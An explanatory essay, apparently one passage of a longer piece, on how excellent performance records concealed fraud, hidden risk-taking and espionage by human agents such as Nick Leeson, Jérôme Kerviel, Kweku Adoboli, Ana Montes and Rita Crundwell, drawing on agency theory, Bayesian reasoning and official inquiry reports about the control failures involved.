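# Human agents whose excellent performance concealed disloyalty or hidden risk-taking

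## How can good results hide bad conduct?

Employers, governments and investors mostly decide whom to trust by looking at results. This usually works, but some of the people who did their organisations the most harm had excellent records while they were doing it. Rogue traders, embezzlers, fraudulent scientists and long-serving spies have all managed this, in rather different ways.

Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba throughout her sixteen years there while producing analysis that her supervisors admired. The agency gave her an award for meritorious service in 1990, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) says her supervisors saw her as "a stellar employee". Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the British merchant bank Barings,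 was a "star performer" to his managers, in the words of the official inquiry quoted by The Herald, but the profits they admired did not exist. By the end of 1994 he had hidden losses of more than £200 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), and within two months the losses had quadrupled and bankrupted Barings.

### Why principals judge by results

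Economists call the study of such relationships agency theory. A principal is a person or body that delegates work to an agent, who has some freedom in doing it and usually knows more about what is going on. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, wrote that problems arise when their goals conflict and the principal finds it difficult or expensive to verify what the agent is doing. Both conditions are necessary. The popular account of the 2016 economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2016) illustrates this with insurance. Full insurance would do no harm if people took equal care with or without it. It would also work if an insurer could see every careless act, because the insurer could then refuse to pay for those and still cover true accidents in full.

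In Eisenhardt's account, a principal who cannot see the agent's conduct can either pay to monitor it, through reporting procedures, boards and extra layers of management, or reward outcomes instead. The choice depends a good deal on the job. An hourly wage is enough for a shop cashier because her employer can specify her tasks in advance and check that she does them. Investors pay a technology entrepreneur in shares because they can't list in advance what she should do.

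Trading, research, surgery and intelligence analysis are more like the entrepreneur's work than the cashier's. Eisenhardt's own example is a research scientist who spends company time on a private project, which management cannot detect because the work is so complex. Managers in these fields therefore rely on performance-based oversight, which means deciding how far to trust an agent from the results that the agent delivers or reports. An agent's track record is the sequence of past results on which managers judge the agent. Relying on results is reasonable, because watching an expert closely enough to understand each decision may take a second expert, full time.

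Agency theorists have disagreed about whether paying for outcomes works. Eisenhardt proposed that it makes agents more likely to act in the principal's interest, because the same actions then reward both. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 prize, was less hopeful after 25 years of work on incentives. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he wrote that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that firms sometimes do best with no performance pay at all. The disagreement is largely about how closely the measured result matches what the principal wants.

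Holmström's basic model makes the difficulty precise. The agent chooses an effort *e*, which the principal cannot see. Luck adds a random amount *ε*, and the principal observes only the result:

*x = e + ε*

The best contract in this model bases the agent's pay on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result *x* if the agent worked hard divided by its probability if the agent slacked. A ratio above 1 is evidence of hard work and earns a bonus, while a ratio below 1 brings a penalty.

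A higher result can be evidence of lower effort, even when the numbers are honest. This can happen when a business has good times and bad times, so that results cluster around two values. A result at the bottom of the good-times cluster may beat one at the top of the bad-times cluster. The higher result then suggests that the agent coasted in easy conditions, while the lower one suggests that the agent worked hard in difficult ones.

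The basic model assumes that the agent may be lazy. It excludes forging *x*, raising it by means the principal would forbid, and having a second activity that *x* doesn't measure, all of which real agents have done.

### Three patterns

The cases fall into three patterns, which differ in what a principal would have had to check.

| Pattern | What the principal sees | What stays hidden | Example |
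|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | Success that did not happen | The true result | Leeson's trading profits at Barings |
| Real results, hidden risk | Success that did happen | The chance of a very large loss | BP's oil exploration before the Gulf of Mexico spill |
| Good work, betrayal elsewhere | Work that deserves its praise | Harm done outside the measured work | Montes's analysis for the Defense Intelligence Agency |

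Invented results are the easiest to put into Holmström's framework. Let the principal care only about the agent's main task, *e₁*, while the performance measure also picks up a second activity, *e₂*, which is manipulation:

*x = e₁ + e₂*

The more strongly the principal rewards *x*, the more manipulation it gets along with the real work. Holmström applied this to Wells Fargo, an American bank that measured its branch managers' sales performance daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the managers bonuses but brought in only about $2.6 million for the bank, which later paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta's public schools, where test scores carried rewards, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and school principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers.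 Somebody can check for deceptions like these simply by telephoning the customers or giving the pupils another test.

Checking that results are real does not reveal hidden risk. BP's exploration arm was encouraged to search for oil more aggressively, and Holmström thought this probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico spill, though it was one of several explanations. Successful exploration is easy to measure, but safety is much harder to measure, and a short delay in repairing a backup part may seem to cost almost nothing. The oil and the savings were real, but the figures left out tail risk, which is the chance of a rare and very large loss. A short track record is unlikely to include such a loss.

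Montes's pattern is different again, since a reviewer could have checked her work for years without learning anything about her loyalty. Holmström's informativeness principle explains why. An additional signal is useful if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the principal already knows. In his example of burglary insurance, a break-in is evidence about whether the householder took precautions, but the size of the loss adds nothing if the precautions affect only the chance of a break-in and not the damage. Similarly, one more excellent appraisal of an analyst's reports may be accurate and still not help show whom she is working for.

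These categories can overlap. Leeson invented profits to hide real losses on unauthorised bets, so his case involved both faked results and hidden risk. A principal who had checked either the profits or the positions could have caught him.

### What a clean record is worth

How much should a run of good reviews reduce suspicion? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an exact answer once the inputs are fixed:

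*odds of disloyalty after the record = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a disloyal agent would produce this record, divided by the probability that a loyal one would. (Holmström's ratio instead compares hard work with slacking.) The odds of disloyalty before considering the record come from the base rate, which is the share of agents in the population who are disloyal.

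In this example, the base rate of disloyalty is 1 agent in 1,000, or 0.1%, and an agent has passed ten independent yearly reviews. The pass rates below are illustrative.

| Disloyal agents pass | Loyal agents pass | Likelihood ratio after ten passes | Chance that the agent is disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.58 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 80% | 8.4 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 95% | 0.0016 | 0.00016% |

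The top row shows the extreme case of Montes's pattern. If loyal and disloyal agents are equally likely to pass, then ten passes, or even a hundred, should not change how much we suspect an agent.

In the next row, disloyalty does some damage to the work, perhaps because the second job is tiring. Each pass multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 0.90/0.95, so ten passes multiply them by (0.90/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.58. This is evidence of loyalty, but it builds up slowly. It takes about 13 clean years to halve the original odds and about 43 to cut them to a tenth, which is longer than most careers.

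The 99% row describes fabricators, and it shows that a perfect record can be a reason for suspicion. Honest traders and scientists have bad years because markets fall and experiments fail, but someone who makes up results can avoid them. Out of 100,000 agents, 100 of them fabricators, about 90 fabricators would still have a perfect record after ten reviews, against roughly 10,700 of the 99,900 honest agents. An agent with a perfect record is therefore about eight times as likely to be a fabricator as an agent picked at random. The Barings inquiry reasoned in much the same way about Leeson, whose authorised business was arbitrage, the supposedly riskless trade of exploiting small price differences between two exchanges. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the inquiry board thought such profits "should have been viewed as abnormal and questionable" (Hansard,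 1995), though Leeson's managers had taken them as a sign of talent.

Even after an eightfold increase, the probability of fabrication is low because it started so low. About 119 of every 120 people with that perfect record are honest, and a manager who treated them all as suspects would do great harm to catch one fabricator. A flawless record in a noisy job is a reason to look at the underlying evidence, but it is far from proof of guilt.

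A record of passed reviews can be strong evidence of loyalty, but the reviews have to test for the misconduct itself. In the bottom row, where they do and half of the disloyal agents fail each year, ten passes lower the probability of disloyalty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600,000.

The most doubtful assumption here is that the reviews are independent. The same supervisor often does the review each year, by the same method and with last year's good mark in mind, and an agent who has deceived that supervisor once can probably do it again. At the extreme, ten reviews carry no more information than one. The slightly tired spy's record would then lower suspicion only from 0.1% to 0.095%, and the fabricator's perfect record would raise it only to about 0.12%. Long track records probably deserve less weight than their length suggests, whether they raise or lower suspicion.

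### The cases that nobody sees

Everything known about how trusted insiders deceive comes from those who were exposed, and they may have been more careless, greedier or unluckier than the rest. This selection problem affects every kind of case. A counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, "We only really catch the dumb spies", and attributed Montes's capture to luck. He could be right, but checking would require evidence about spies who were never caught. Similarly, a rogue trader who hides a loss, wins the money back and stops may leave no scandal to study.

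The selection problem also makes some statistics hard to use. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of fraud by people against their employers. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, and the longer a fraudster had worked for an organisation, the more the fraud cost. ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reported from the same research that 88% of fraudsters had passed pre-employment background checks without a red flag.

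These figures cover only known fraudsters, so each gives half of a likelihood ratio, and the other half is the rate among honest employees. A clean background check is no evidence of honesty if 88% of honest employees also have one, and weak evidence if 99% do. The 84% figure needs the same comparison, because many honest people may show a behavioural red flag at some point, and colleagues are more likely to remember one after an arrest. The tenure finding fits the idea that trust grows over time and gives a dishonest employee more freedom, but it would fit equally well if long service simply brought seniority and access to larger sums.

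The amount of hidden fraud can sometimes be estimated. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to all of its former clients. Because these companies were not scrutinized for having been caught, the frauds found among them could be used to estimate how many normally stay hidden. The evidence suggested that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that around 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any given year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%).

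Starting from that base rate of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the fabricator's likelihood ratio of 8.4 would raise the probability of fabrication to about 48%. But the estimate is for companies, and a company can commit fraud when only a handful of its many thousands of employees take part. It therefore cannot be used as the share of individual traders, scientists or analysts who are deceiving their employers. That share is likely to be far smaller, and most people with outstanding records have earned them honestly.

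## How did rogue traders hide their positions behind good results?

Leeson's losses reached £927 million, enough to close Barings in February 1995. Two later traders lost more. Jérôme Kerviel cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, and Kweku Adoboli cost the Swiss bank UBS $2.3 billion in 2011. All three reported fast-growing profits while making large bets without their banks' permission.

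### The missing half of the trade

Trading banks divide work between a front office, whose staff buy and sell, and a back office, whose staff confirm each trade with the other party, settle it and record it. Many also have a middle office, which helps traders with paperwork and runs the first checks on their profits and positions.

The three traders dealt heavily in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as a whole stock index, on a later date at a price agreed now. The exchange initially takes only a deposit, called margin, and demands more cash (a margin call) whenever the price moves against the trader. A trader can therefore make a huge bet with a small sum, but needs a steady supply of money to keep a losing bet open.

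Barings and Société Générale expected their traders to keep purchases and sales matched, as arbitrage requires. If the whole market falls, the gain on one side then roughly cancels the loss on the other. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) explains that the price differences arbitrage exploits are tiny, so traders have to deal in very large amounts to earn much. Enormous trading volumes were therefore not suspicious in themselves. Banks worried about the directional position, which is a bet on the market's rise or fall without an offsetting trade, and capped it with risk limits. These limits usually applied to the net position, meaning purchases minus sales.

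A trader can satisfy a net limit with a false entry. Suppose he buys €100 million of index futures and also records a sale of the same amount that never took place. The bank's risk system then shows a net position of zero. If the index falls by 10%, he has really lost €10 million, but the fictitious sale shows a gain of €10 million:

*reported profit = real profit + fictitious profit = −€10 million + €10 million = 0*

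The false sale works just as well when the index rises, but then it hides a gain. By slightly adjusting the price of the false trade, the trader can also report a modest profit. But a fictitious trade has no other party, and somebody in the back office will eventually try to confirm it.

### Barings: one man in both offices

Leeson did not have this difficulty, because he ran the back office in Singapore as well as the trading.

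Barings authorised him to carry out clients' orders and to do "switching", the bank's term for arbitrage between the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, and the Japanese exchanges. If he bought futures on the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, in Osaka, he had to sell the equivalent in Singapore. He had no authority to sell options, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the official report.

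Leeson began taking forbidden positions almost as soon as he started trading in 1992, and he kept them in account 88888. It was nominally an error account, which brokers use to hold mismatched trades until they are resolved. He asked a systems consultant to drop the account from the daily reports to London. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, from confidential documents drawn up for the bank's administrators, that he also had staff shred one copy of the account's statements and give him the other.

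To report profits as well as hide losses, Leeson used cross trades, in which one firm is both buyer and seller because it acts for two accounts. SIMEX permitted these at the market price. Leeson would cross a trade between account 88888 and an account that held Barings' official arbitrage, then tell the settlement staff to change the price in the bank's own books.

On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from the arbitrage account at 18,950 on the exchange floor, but Barings' books showed an average price of 19,019. At ¥500 a point per contract, the extra 69 points gave the arbitrage account about ¥240 million of profit and account 88888 an equal loss. Five such trades in a week moved a net ¥2.2 billion. The staff also split each total into several smaller trades, making them look like genuine arbitrage done at different times of day.

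The official inquiry later compared what Leeson had reported with what he had actually earned. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the figures:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Accumulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| January–February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

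For 1994, the year in which he lost £185 million, his managers proposed to pay him a bonus of about $720,000.

The losing positions produced constant margin calls, and London supplied most of the cash to meet them. Clarke told Parliament (Hansard) that nobody there independently checked the requests or tried to match them to known trades. Managers seem to have thought they were lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why they were apparently lending more than £300 million against only about £31 million of the clients' collateral. The total sent to Singapore was £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer. Meanwhile, the amount staff could not reconcile in Barings' books grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million in late February 1995.

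Barings' own auditors identified the central weakness in August 1994. They described Leeson's two roles as "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back-office team, signing cheques and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank. The regional operations manager told them that Leeson would give up these duties at once, but Leeson kept them all. Senior managers also rejected the auditors' proposal for a dedicated risk manager in Singapore, saying there was too little work for one.

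This was probably the last good chance to save the bank. At the end of 1994 Leeson's hidden losses were still well below the group's capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses then. But Leeson had sold about 71,000 options on the Nikkei, most of which would make him money only if the index stayed near its level at the time. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, the index fell, and he responded by buying futures in larger and larger amounts.

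In early February he briefly won back everything he had lost since the new year. Then all his markets moved against his positions, and a quarter of the final loss came on a single day. By late February, managers in London believed that the bank had sold a net 30,112 Nikkei contracts in Singapore, offsetting its purchases in Osaka. It had actually bought a net 21,928 there, which added to its Osaka position. The accumulated loss was £827 million on 27 February, and closing the remaining positions raised it to £927 million.

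### Société Générale: a profit too large to report

Kerviel never controlled the back office, so he had to keep his false trades away from it. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he did this for more than two years.

Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants, which are leveraged bets on a share or index that expire if the price crosses a set barrier. The bank sold these warrants to clients, and Kerviel was supposed to hedge them by buying or selling the underlying asset so that the bank had little at stake. From July 2007 he also bought competitors' mispriced warrants and hedged those with futures, a form of arbitrage. His whole desk had a market risk limit of €125 million.

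Kerviel's first concealed positions, in 2005, were worth no more than €15 million. In January 2007 his direct manager resigned, and the bank left the post empty until April. For two and a half months the desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly earnings without any real control over the desk, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading book. By the end of March he had built up a bet of about €5.5 billion on a fall in share prices, mostly through futures on the German DAX index.

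The manager who arrived in April had no experience of running a trading desk. He checked each day's net position against the €125 million limit, and the inspectors thought he did this satisfactorily, but the fictitious trades had already cancelled out the bet in that figure. He did not regularly look at the database of individual trades or at the tool that explained where profits came from. Either would have exposed the bet, which had reached €28 billion by the end of June.

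The inspectors sorted Kerviel's methods into three groups:

| Method | What it hid | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious trades opposite to his real ones | The size of the bet and its unrealised gains or losses | 947 |
| Pairs of fictitious trades, buying and selling the same quantity at different prices | Gains or losses on positions he had closed | 115 |
| Provisions, which are manual corrections to a book's value | Gains during the month | At least 9 |

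For the 947 opposite trades, Kerviel chose types that nobody would confirm for a while. Some had a start date weeks away, and the back office normally contacted the other party only a few days before that date. Others named a subsidiary of the bank, and staff compared the subsidiary's books with the parent's only once a month. Many gave the counterparty as "pending" or left it blank. Kerviel cancelled each trade before staff were due to check it and replaced it with a new one.

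Kerviel's paired trades were simpler. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This left no position but created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million to offset a real gain. For the provisions, he used a feature meant for trading assistants, who corrected small errors in the pricing models with it. Genuine corrections rarely exceeded €1 million, but one provision he entered on 10 January 2008 was for nearly €1.5 billion. It went unchallenged at first because staff reviewed provisions only at the end of each month.

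He needed a correction that large because he was hiding a profit. His bets lost money in May and June 2007, when his paired trades showed fictitious gains averaging about €138 million. Share prices then fell, and from August the same kind of trade showed fictitious losses averaging about €442 million. When he closed his index positions at the end of the year, he had made about €1.5 billion. Reporting that profit would have revealed the bet, since no trader with his limits could have earned close to that much.

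Kerviel included a small part of his hidden gains in his reported results. He declared €43 million of trading earnings for 2007, six times as much as the year before, and attributed €25 million of this to arbitrage in competitors' warrants. Inspectors reconstructed those trades and could account for only about €3 million. The rest came from unauthorised trading, and they traced some of it directly to the hidden bet. He had moved €1.51 billion of gains out of one portfolio and offset them with fictitious losses of only €1.47 billion. The remaining €39 million covered his losses on individual shares and improved his reported results.

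The inspectors found no sign that he had stolen anything, though the results helped his case for a bonus. He had received €60,000 for 2006. According to the bank's interim report, he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and obtained €300,000.

Control staff often noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades. The interim report of February 2008 lists 75 alerts, meaning email exchanges in which they raised such oddities, and the final report in May revised the total to 74. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. One trade was due to mature on a Saturday. A July 2007 alert concerned a transaction with a face value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty. The intra-group accounts also showed earnings discrepancies of more than €1 billion.

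The count of 74 alerts is hard to judge because the inspectors compiled it afterwards, when they knew whose trades to search for, and did not publish how many alerts honest traders on busy desks had generated. The sums are stronger evidence. A desk with a €125 million limit had no obvious reason to produce a €1 billion discrepancy, however untidy its paperwork.

Most of the staff who raised these alerts followed their procedures, which required them to clear up the anomaly. Kerviel helped them do so by cancelling or correcting the trade, offering an explanation and sometimes forwarding a forged email (the inspectors found seven). He also varied his methods so that he would deal with the same control staff less often, though some still raised several alerts about his trades. Few of the staff checked whether his explanations were true or told their superiors about the amounts involved, because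 their instructions did not explicitly require it.

He may also have had help. The February report found no evidence of collusion, but by May the inspectors suspected the middle-office assistant who worked with him. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and seven provisions of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors thought that nobody could have calculated this figure without knowing about the false trades. They could not question him while the criminal investigation continued, and they left it to the courts to decide whether he was an accomplice. The assistant reported to the operations division rather than to the traders so that he could act as a first check on them, and if he did help Kerviel, that safeguard failed.

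### UBS: helping the trader clear his discrepancies

The loss at Société Générale prompted UBS to examine its own defences. In July 2008 its operational risk staff concluded that a rogue trader could not systematically exploit the bank's controls over a long period. They found some weaknesses, including a poor culture of challenging traders and reports on cancelled and amended trades that failed to pick out abnormal patterns. They also suggested a separate review of the business in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share.

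Adoboli worked on the ETF desk in London and began concealing trades that December. Two years later, the risk staff reported that the bank had dealt with the weaknesses. They thought the separate ETF review was unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk.

The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the bank's regulator in Britain, gives most of the detail about what followed. UBS allowed the desk to trade shares and index futures, partly for the bank's own profit. In 2011 it set a net limit of $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Adoboli took far larger positions in index futures and hid them with fictitious trades that appeared profitable.

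His methods were much like Kerviel's. The front-office system let him record a futures trade with a counterparty called "internal", without naming a department or creating a matching entry on the other side. He invented ETF trades with distant settlement dates or unrealistic prices. He also entered genuine futures trades late, which let him manipulate the profit and loss in the meantime.

Adoboli's desk earned $9 million in all of 2010 and $21 million in the first quarter of 2011. By the second quarter, revenue stood at $52 million. The FSA's wording does not make clear whether that figure covers the quarter or the half-year, but even if it covers the half-year, the desk had earned nearly six times its 2010 revenue in six months. Some growth was to be expected because the desk had just moved into a new division with higher risk limits, but revenue had grown several times faster than the limits.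 Neither the managers above Adoboli nor Product Control, the finance team responsible for validating the desk's profits, asked how the desk had earned so much.

Between 23 June and 15 July 2011 the desk exceeded its limits four times. On one occasion the supervisor congratulated the desk on the day's profit, but he also told his own superior and reminded the traders that they needed permission to exceed the limit. On another, Adoboli asked permission to hold the position overnight. Nobody took specific action over the other two breaches.

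His supervisor was now in the United States, but the automatic reports on cancelled, amended and late ETF trades were still going to his previous supervisor. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders on the desk.

This left the Operations Division, whose reconciliations did pick up some of the false trades. Its staff generally saw their job as helping traders to clear such discrepancies, and they relied on the traders' explanations. Junior staff had come to expect many discrepancies from the ETF desk, so another one did not seem worth reporting. The FSA added that some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, which may have made them reluctant to challenge the front office.

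In August a colleague asked Adoboli about some one-sided internal futures. He said he had been too busy to enter the correct ETF trades and had used the futures as a stand-in. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not investigate properly. That month he also asked Product Control to suspend $1.6 billion of profit and loss, a step normally used to allow for booking errors and delays. A junior controller accepted the requests without adequately challenging them. A risk committee discussed an unexplained difference of 209 million Swiss francs and decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the difference on 31 August, two weeks before the bank discovered its loss.

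### Did their managers know?

Rogue traders often argue that their superiors knew about the trading, or at least preferred not to look while it made money. The evidence for this varies considerably among the three banks.

The evidence that head office knew, or could have known, about a rogue trader's positions is strongest at Barings. The Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995) reports that, within a week of the collapse, a lawyer for SIMEX said the bank's head office appeared to have "[taken] a bet on the market". SIMEX had an obvious interest in blaming London. But according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, inspectors appointed by Singapore's government found that Baring Securities, another group company, had received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day. Leeson had removed account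 88888 from the ordinary reports to London, but not from the file that listed margin.

Barings also received direct warnings in its last weeks. On 11 January 1995 an official at SIMEX wrote to the bank about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888. According to The Independent, he complained that he could not get an adequate explanation just because Leeson was away. The external auditors then queried a missing $75 million, and on 13 February the head of group risk told the management committee that it was an "operational error".

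The Singapore inspectors accused Peter Norris, chief executive of the investment bank, and James Bax, the senior Barings manager in Singapore, of playing down this discrepancy and discouraging an independent investigation. Both men denied it, but the inspectors did not believe them. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* quotes the inspectors' view that managers could have remained unaware of the account only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth".

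The British inquiry was less severe about motives, blaming managerial confusion and a failure of controls. It found that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for supervising Leeson throughout 1994. Leeson refused to cooperate, and the inquiry could not establish whether he had acted alone. Both inquiries concluded that London had enough information to find the losses, but they disagreed about why nobody used it.

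Kerviel's managers tolerated some forbidden trading. He and his first manager had exchanged emails since November 2004 about directional bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day. In July 2005 this manager found an uncovered overnight position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz, and gave him only an informal reprimand. The inspectors, who were employees of the bank, concluded that this tolerance had let Kerviel operate more freely, but that no superior knew of the false trades or the size of the hidden positions. The bank had good reason to prefer that conclusion, and the inspectors could not interview the first manager because he had left.

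The French courts did not accept the managers' tolerance as an excuse, and in 2010 a Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and computer misuse. But in 2016 an appeal court in Versailles cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's poor controls had contributed to the loss.

Adoboli said at his trial that UBS had encouraged its traders to take risks beyond their limits. In November 2012 the jury convicted him of two counts of fraud by abuse of position and acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million and found that supervisors had not actively discouraged risk-taking, since nobody disciplined the desk for exceeding its limits. This supports part of Adoboli's complaint, but excusing a reported breach is quite different from approving fictitious trades.

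### Profits that nobody asked to have explained

At each bank, managers took confidence from the profits when they should have asked where the money came from. Net profits at Leeson's unit rose from S$2 million in 1992 to S$20 million in 1993. According to Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed*, this protected him from outside interference. His arbitrage eventually provided more than 60% of the revenue from Barings' worldwide derivatives business. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising".

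Senior managers at Barings assumed that most of Leeson's reported profit came from Nikkei futures, although by his own false figures about five times as much came from Japanese government bonds. The managers also seem not to have wondered why larger rivals with more capital were leaving such an apparently easy, riskless profit to Barings.

A good profit becomes suspicious when it doesn't fit the trading that is supposed to have produced it. Kerviel's €25 million profit ranked only 15th among the 143 traders in his division, which grew rapidly in 2007, so it was suspicious only in comparison with the work he was supposed to be doing. At UBS, the warning sign was that the desk's end-of-day positions could not account for its profits.

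In the second half of 2007, Kerviel and a colleague traded competitors' warrants with a hedged value of about €916 million. Their average margin was 0.6%, which earned them about €5.5 million, and Kerviel's share was about €3 million. To earn €25 million honestly at the same margin, he would have needed more than €4 billion of these trades. The inspectors made this simple calculation in 2008 from the bank's trading records, which his manager could have checked on any day of the previous year.

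## What happens when people check their own work?

A manager can check a trader's profits against the trading records only if someone other than the trader keeps those records. Leeson kept his own. Rita Crundwell and Toshihide Iguchi also kept their own records, and both lasted much longer than he did. Crundwell stole for more than twenty years from the small Illinois town where she was comptroller, and Iguchi, a bond trader in New York, hid his losses for about eleven. The standard defence is segregation of duties, which splits a transaction among several people so that no one person can both commit a wrong and hide it.

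### Splitting a transaction

*Personnel and Payroll*, guidance from AGA, an American association of government accountants, lists four duties that different people should perform: authorising transactions, recording them, holding the assets, and regularly comparing the assets with the records (reconciling). AGA treats carrying out a transaction as part of authorising it. In a bank, traders usually make deals within limits that somebody else has set, so it helps to count carrying out transactions as a fifth duty.

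The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015) tells agencies to make sure, where practicable, that no one person controls every part of a transaction. But two parts are often enough for a fraud:

| Duties in the same hands | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Authorise and execute | Paying a supplier that does not exist |
| Authorise and record | Cancelling a friend's debt and booking it as uncollectable |
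| Authorise and hold | Declaring good equipment scrap and taking it home |
| Authorise and reconcile | Approving an improper payment, then dismissing the query about it |
| Execute and record | Making a forbidden trade and entering a false one to offset it |
| Execute and hold | Selling assets that belong to a customer |
| Execute and reconcile | Paying oneself and explaining away the gap |
| Record and hold | Pocketing cash and deleting the receipt |
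| Record and reconcile | Making a false entry and certifying that it matches |
| Hold and reconcile | Stealing stock and reporting a full count |

Suppose that a small firm starts the month with $50,000 in the bank. Its bookkeeper pays $20,000 of genuine invoices and also writes herself a cheque for $3,000, which she leaves out of the books:

*books: $50,000 − $20,000 = $30,000*

*bank: $50,000 − $20,000 − $3,000 = $27,000*

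Anyone else who compared the two figures would ask about the missing $3,000. But if the bookkeeper compares them herself, she can write that a deposit of $3,000 is still on its way to the bank, which is a common and innocent reason for such a gap. She then has to carry the imaginary deposit forward each month and increase it if she steals again.

A more careful bookkeeper would record the cheque as a payment to a real supplier. The books and the bank would then both show $27,000, and a colleague who compared only the totals would find nothing wrong. To catch her, the colleague would have to look at the cheque to see who cashed it.

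### Dixon: the comptroller who collected the mail

Rita Crundwell began working in the finance department of Dixon, a town of about 16,000 people, in 1970, while still at high school. She became its comptroller and treasurer in 1983. Cityview (2023) reports that she handled the town's cheques, deposits, financial statements and funding requests. *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* (Sawayda, 2015) reports that colleagues told anyone with a question about money to "ask Rita". In 2011 the council's finance commissioner said that she "looks after every tax dollar as if it were her own". He was a high school typing teacher who had once taught her.

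In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the town's name and called it RSCDA, for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account". The town had no such fund. Only she could withdraw money from it, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* sets out how she filled it. On 8 September 2009, for example, she:

1. wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two of the town's accounts and paid them into a third, the genuine Capital Development Fund;
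2. wrote a cheque for $350,000 on that fund to "Treasurer", signed it as treasurer and paid it into the secret account;
3. forged an invoice from the State of Illinois for a $350,000 sewer project;
4. moved $225,000 from the secret account to her horse-breeding business, to cover the purchase of a horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

Dixon comptroller Rita Crundwell made her theft look like spending on public works by sending the money through the Capital Development Fund, where a payment of $350,000 would not seem strange. She forged 159 invoices to show the auditors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*.

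She took $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, when the theft came to about $370 for every resident. In all, she took $53.7 million. At budget meetings she blamed the town's lack of money on the economy and on late payments from the state. The head of the street department could not resurface roads or replace vehicles because she kept telling him there was no money, and these refusals may have helped her reputation for thrift.

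She openly owned about 400 horses and a $2.1 million motor home on a salary of $80,000. People in the town thought she had prize money or an inheritance. The mayor, Jim Burke, later said that he had raised his suspicions with the town's accounting firm, without result.

To keep the account secret, Crundwell collected the town's mail herself, including the bank statements. When she was away, a relative or a colleague picked it up and set Crundwell's aside. In 2011 she took four weeks of paid leave and twelve weeks unpaid, and a clerk named Kathe Swanson did her job. Crundwell usually told Swanson which statements to request from the bank, but this time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for all of them. One was for an account she had never heard of, with payments for horses and jewellery. She took it to Burke, who went to the FBI, and agents arrested Crundwell in April 2012.

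### Daiwa: trading bonds and guarding them

Iguchi joined the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, as a clerk in 1976. He started trading in 1984 and was running the branch's business in US government bonds two years later, according to *Daiwa Bank Time-Line*. He also headed the custody department, which held bonds for the bank and its customers.

The Federal Reserve's (1995) charges against the bank describe his method, based mostly on his written confession. When he lost money on unauthorised trades, he sold bonds from the custody accounts to cover the loss. He then falsified the branch's records, which he could do because he also had influence over the back office.

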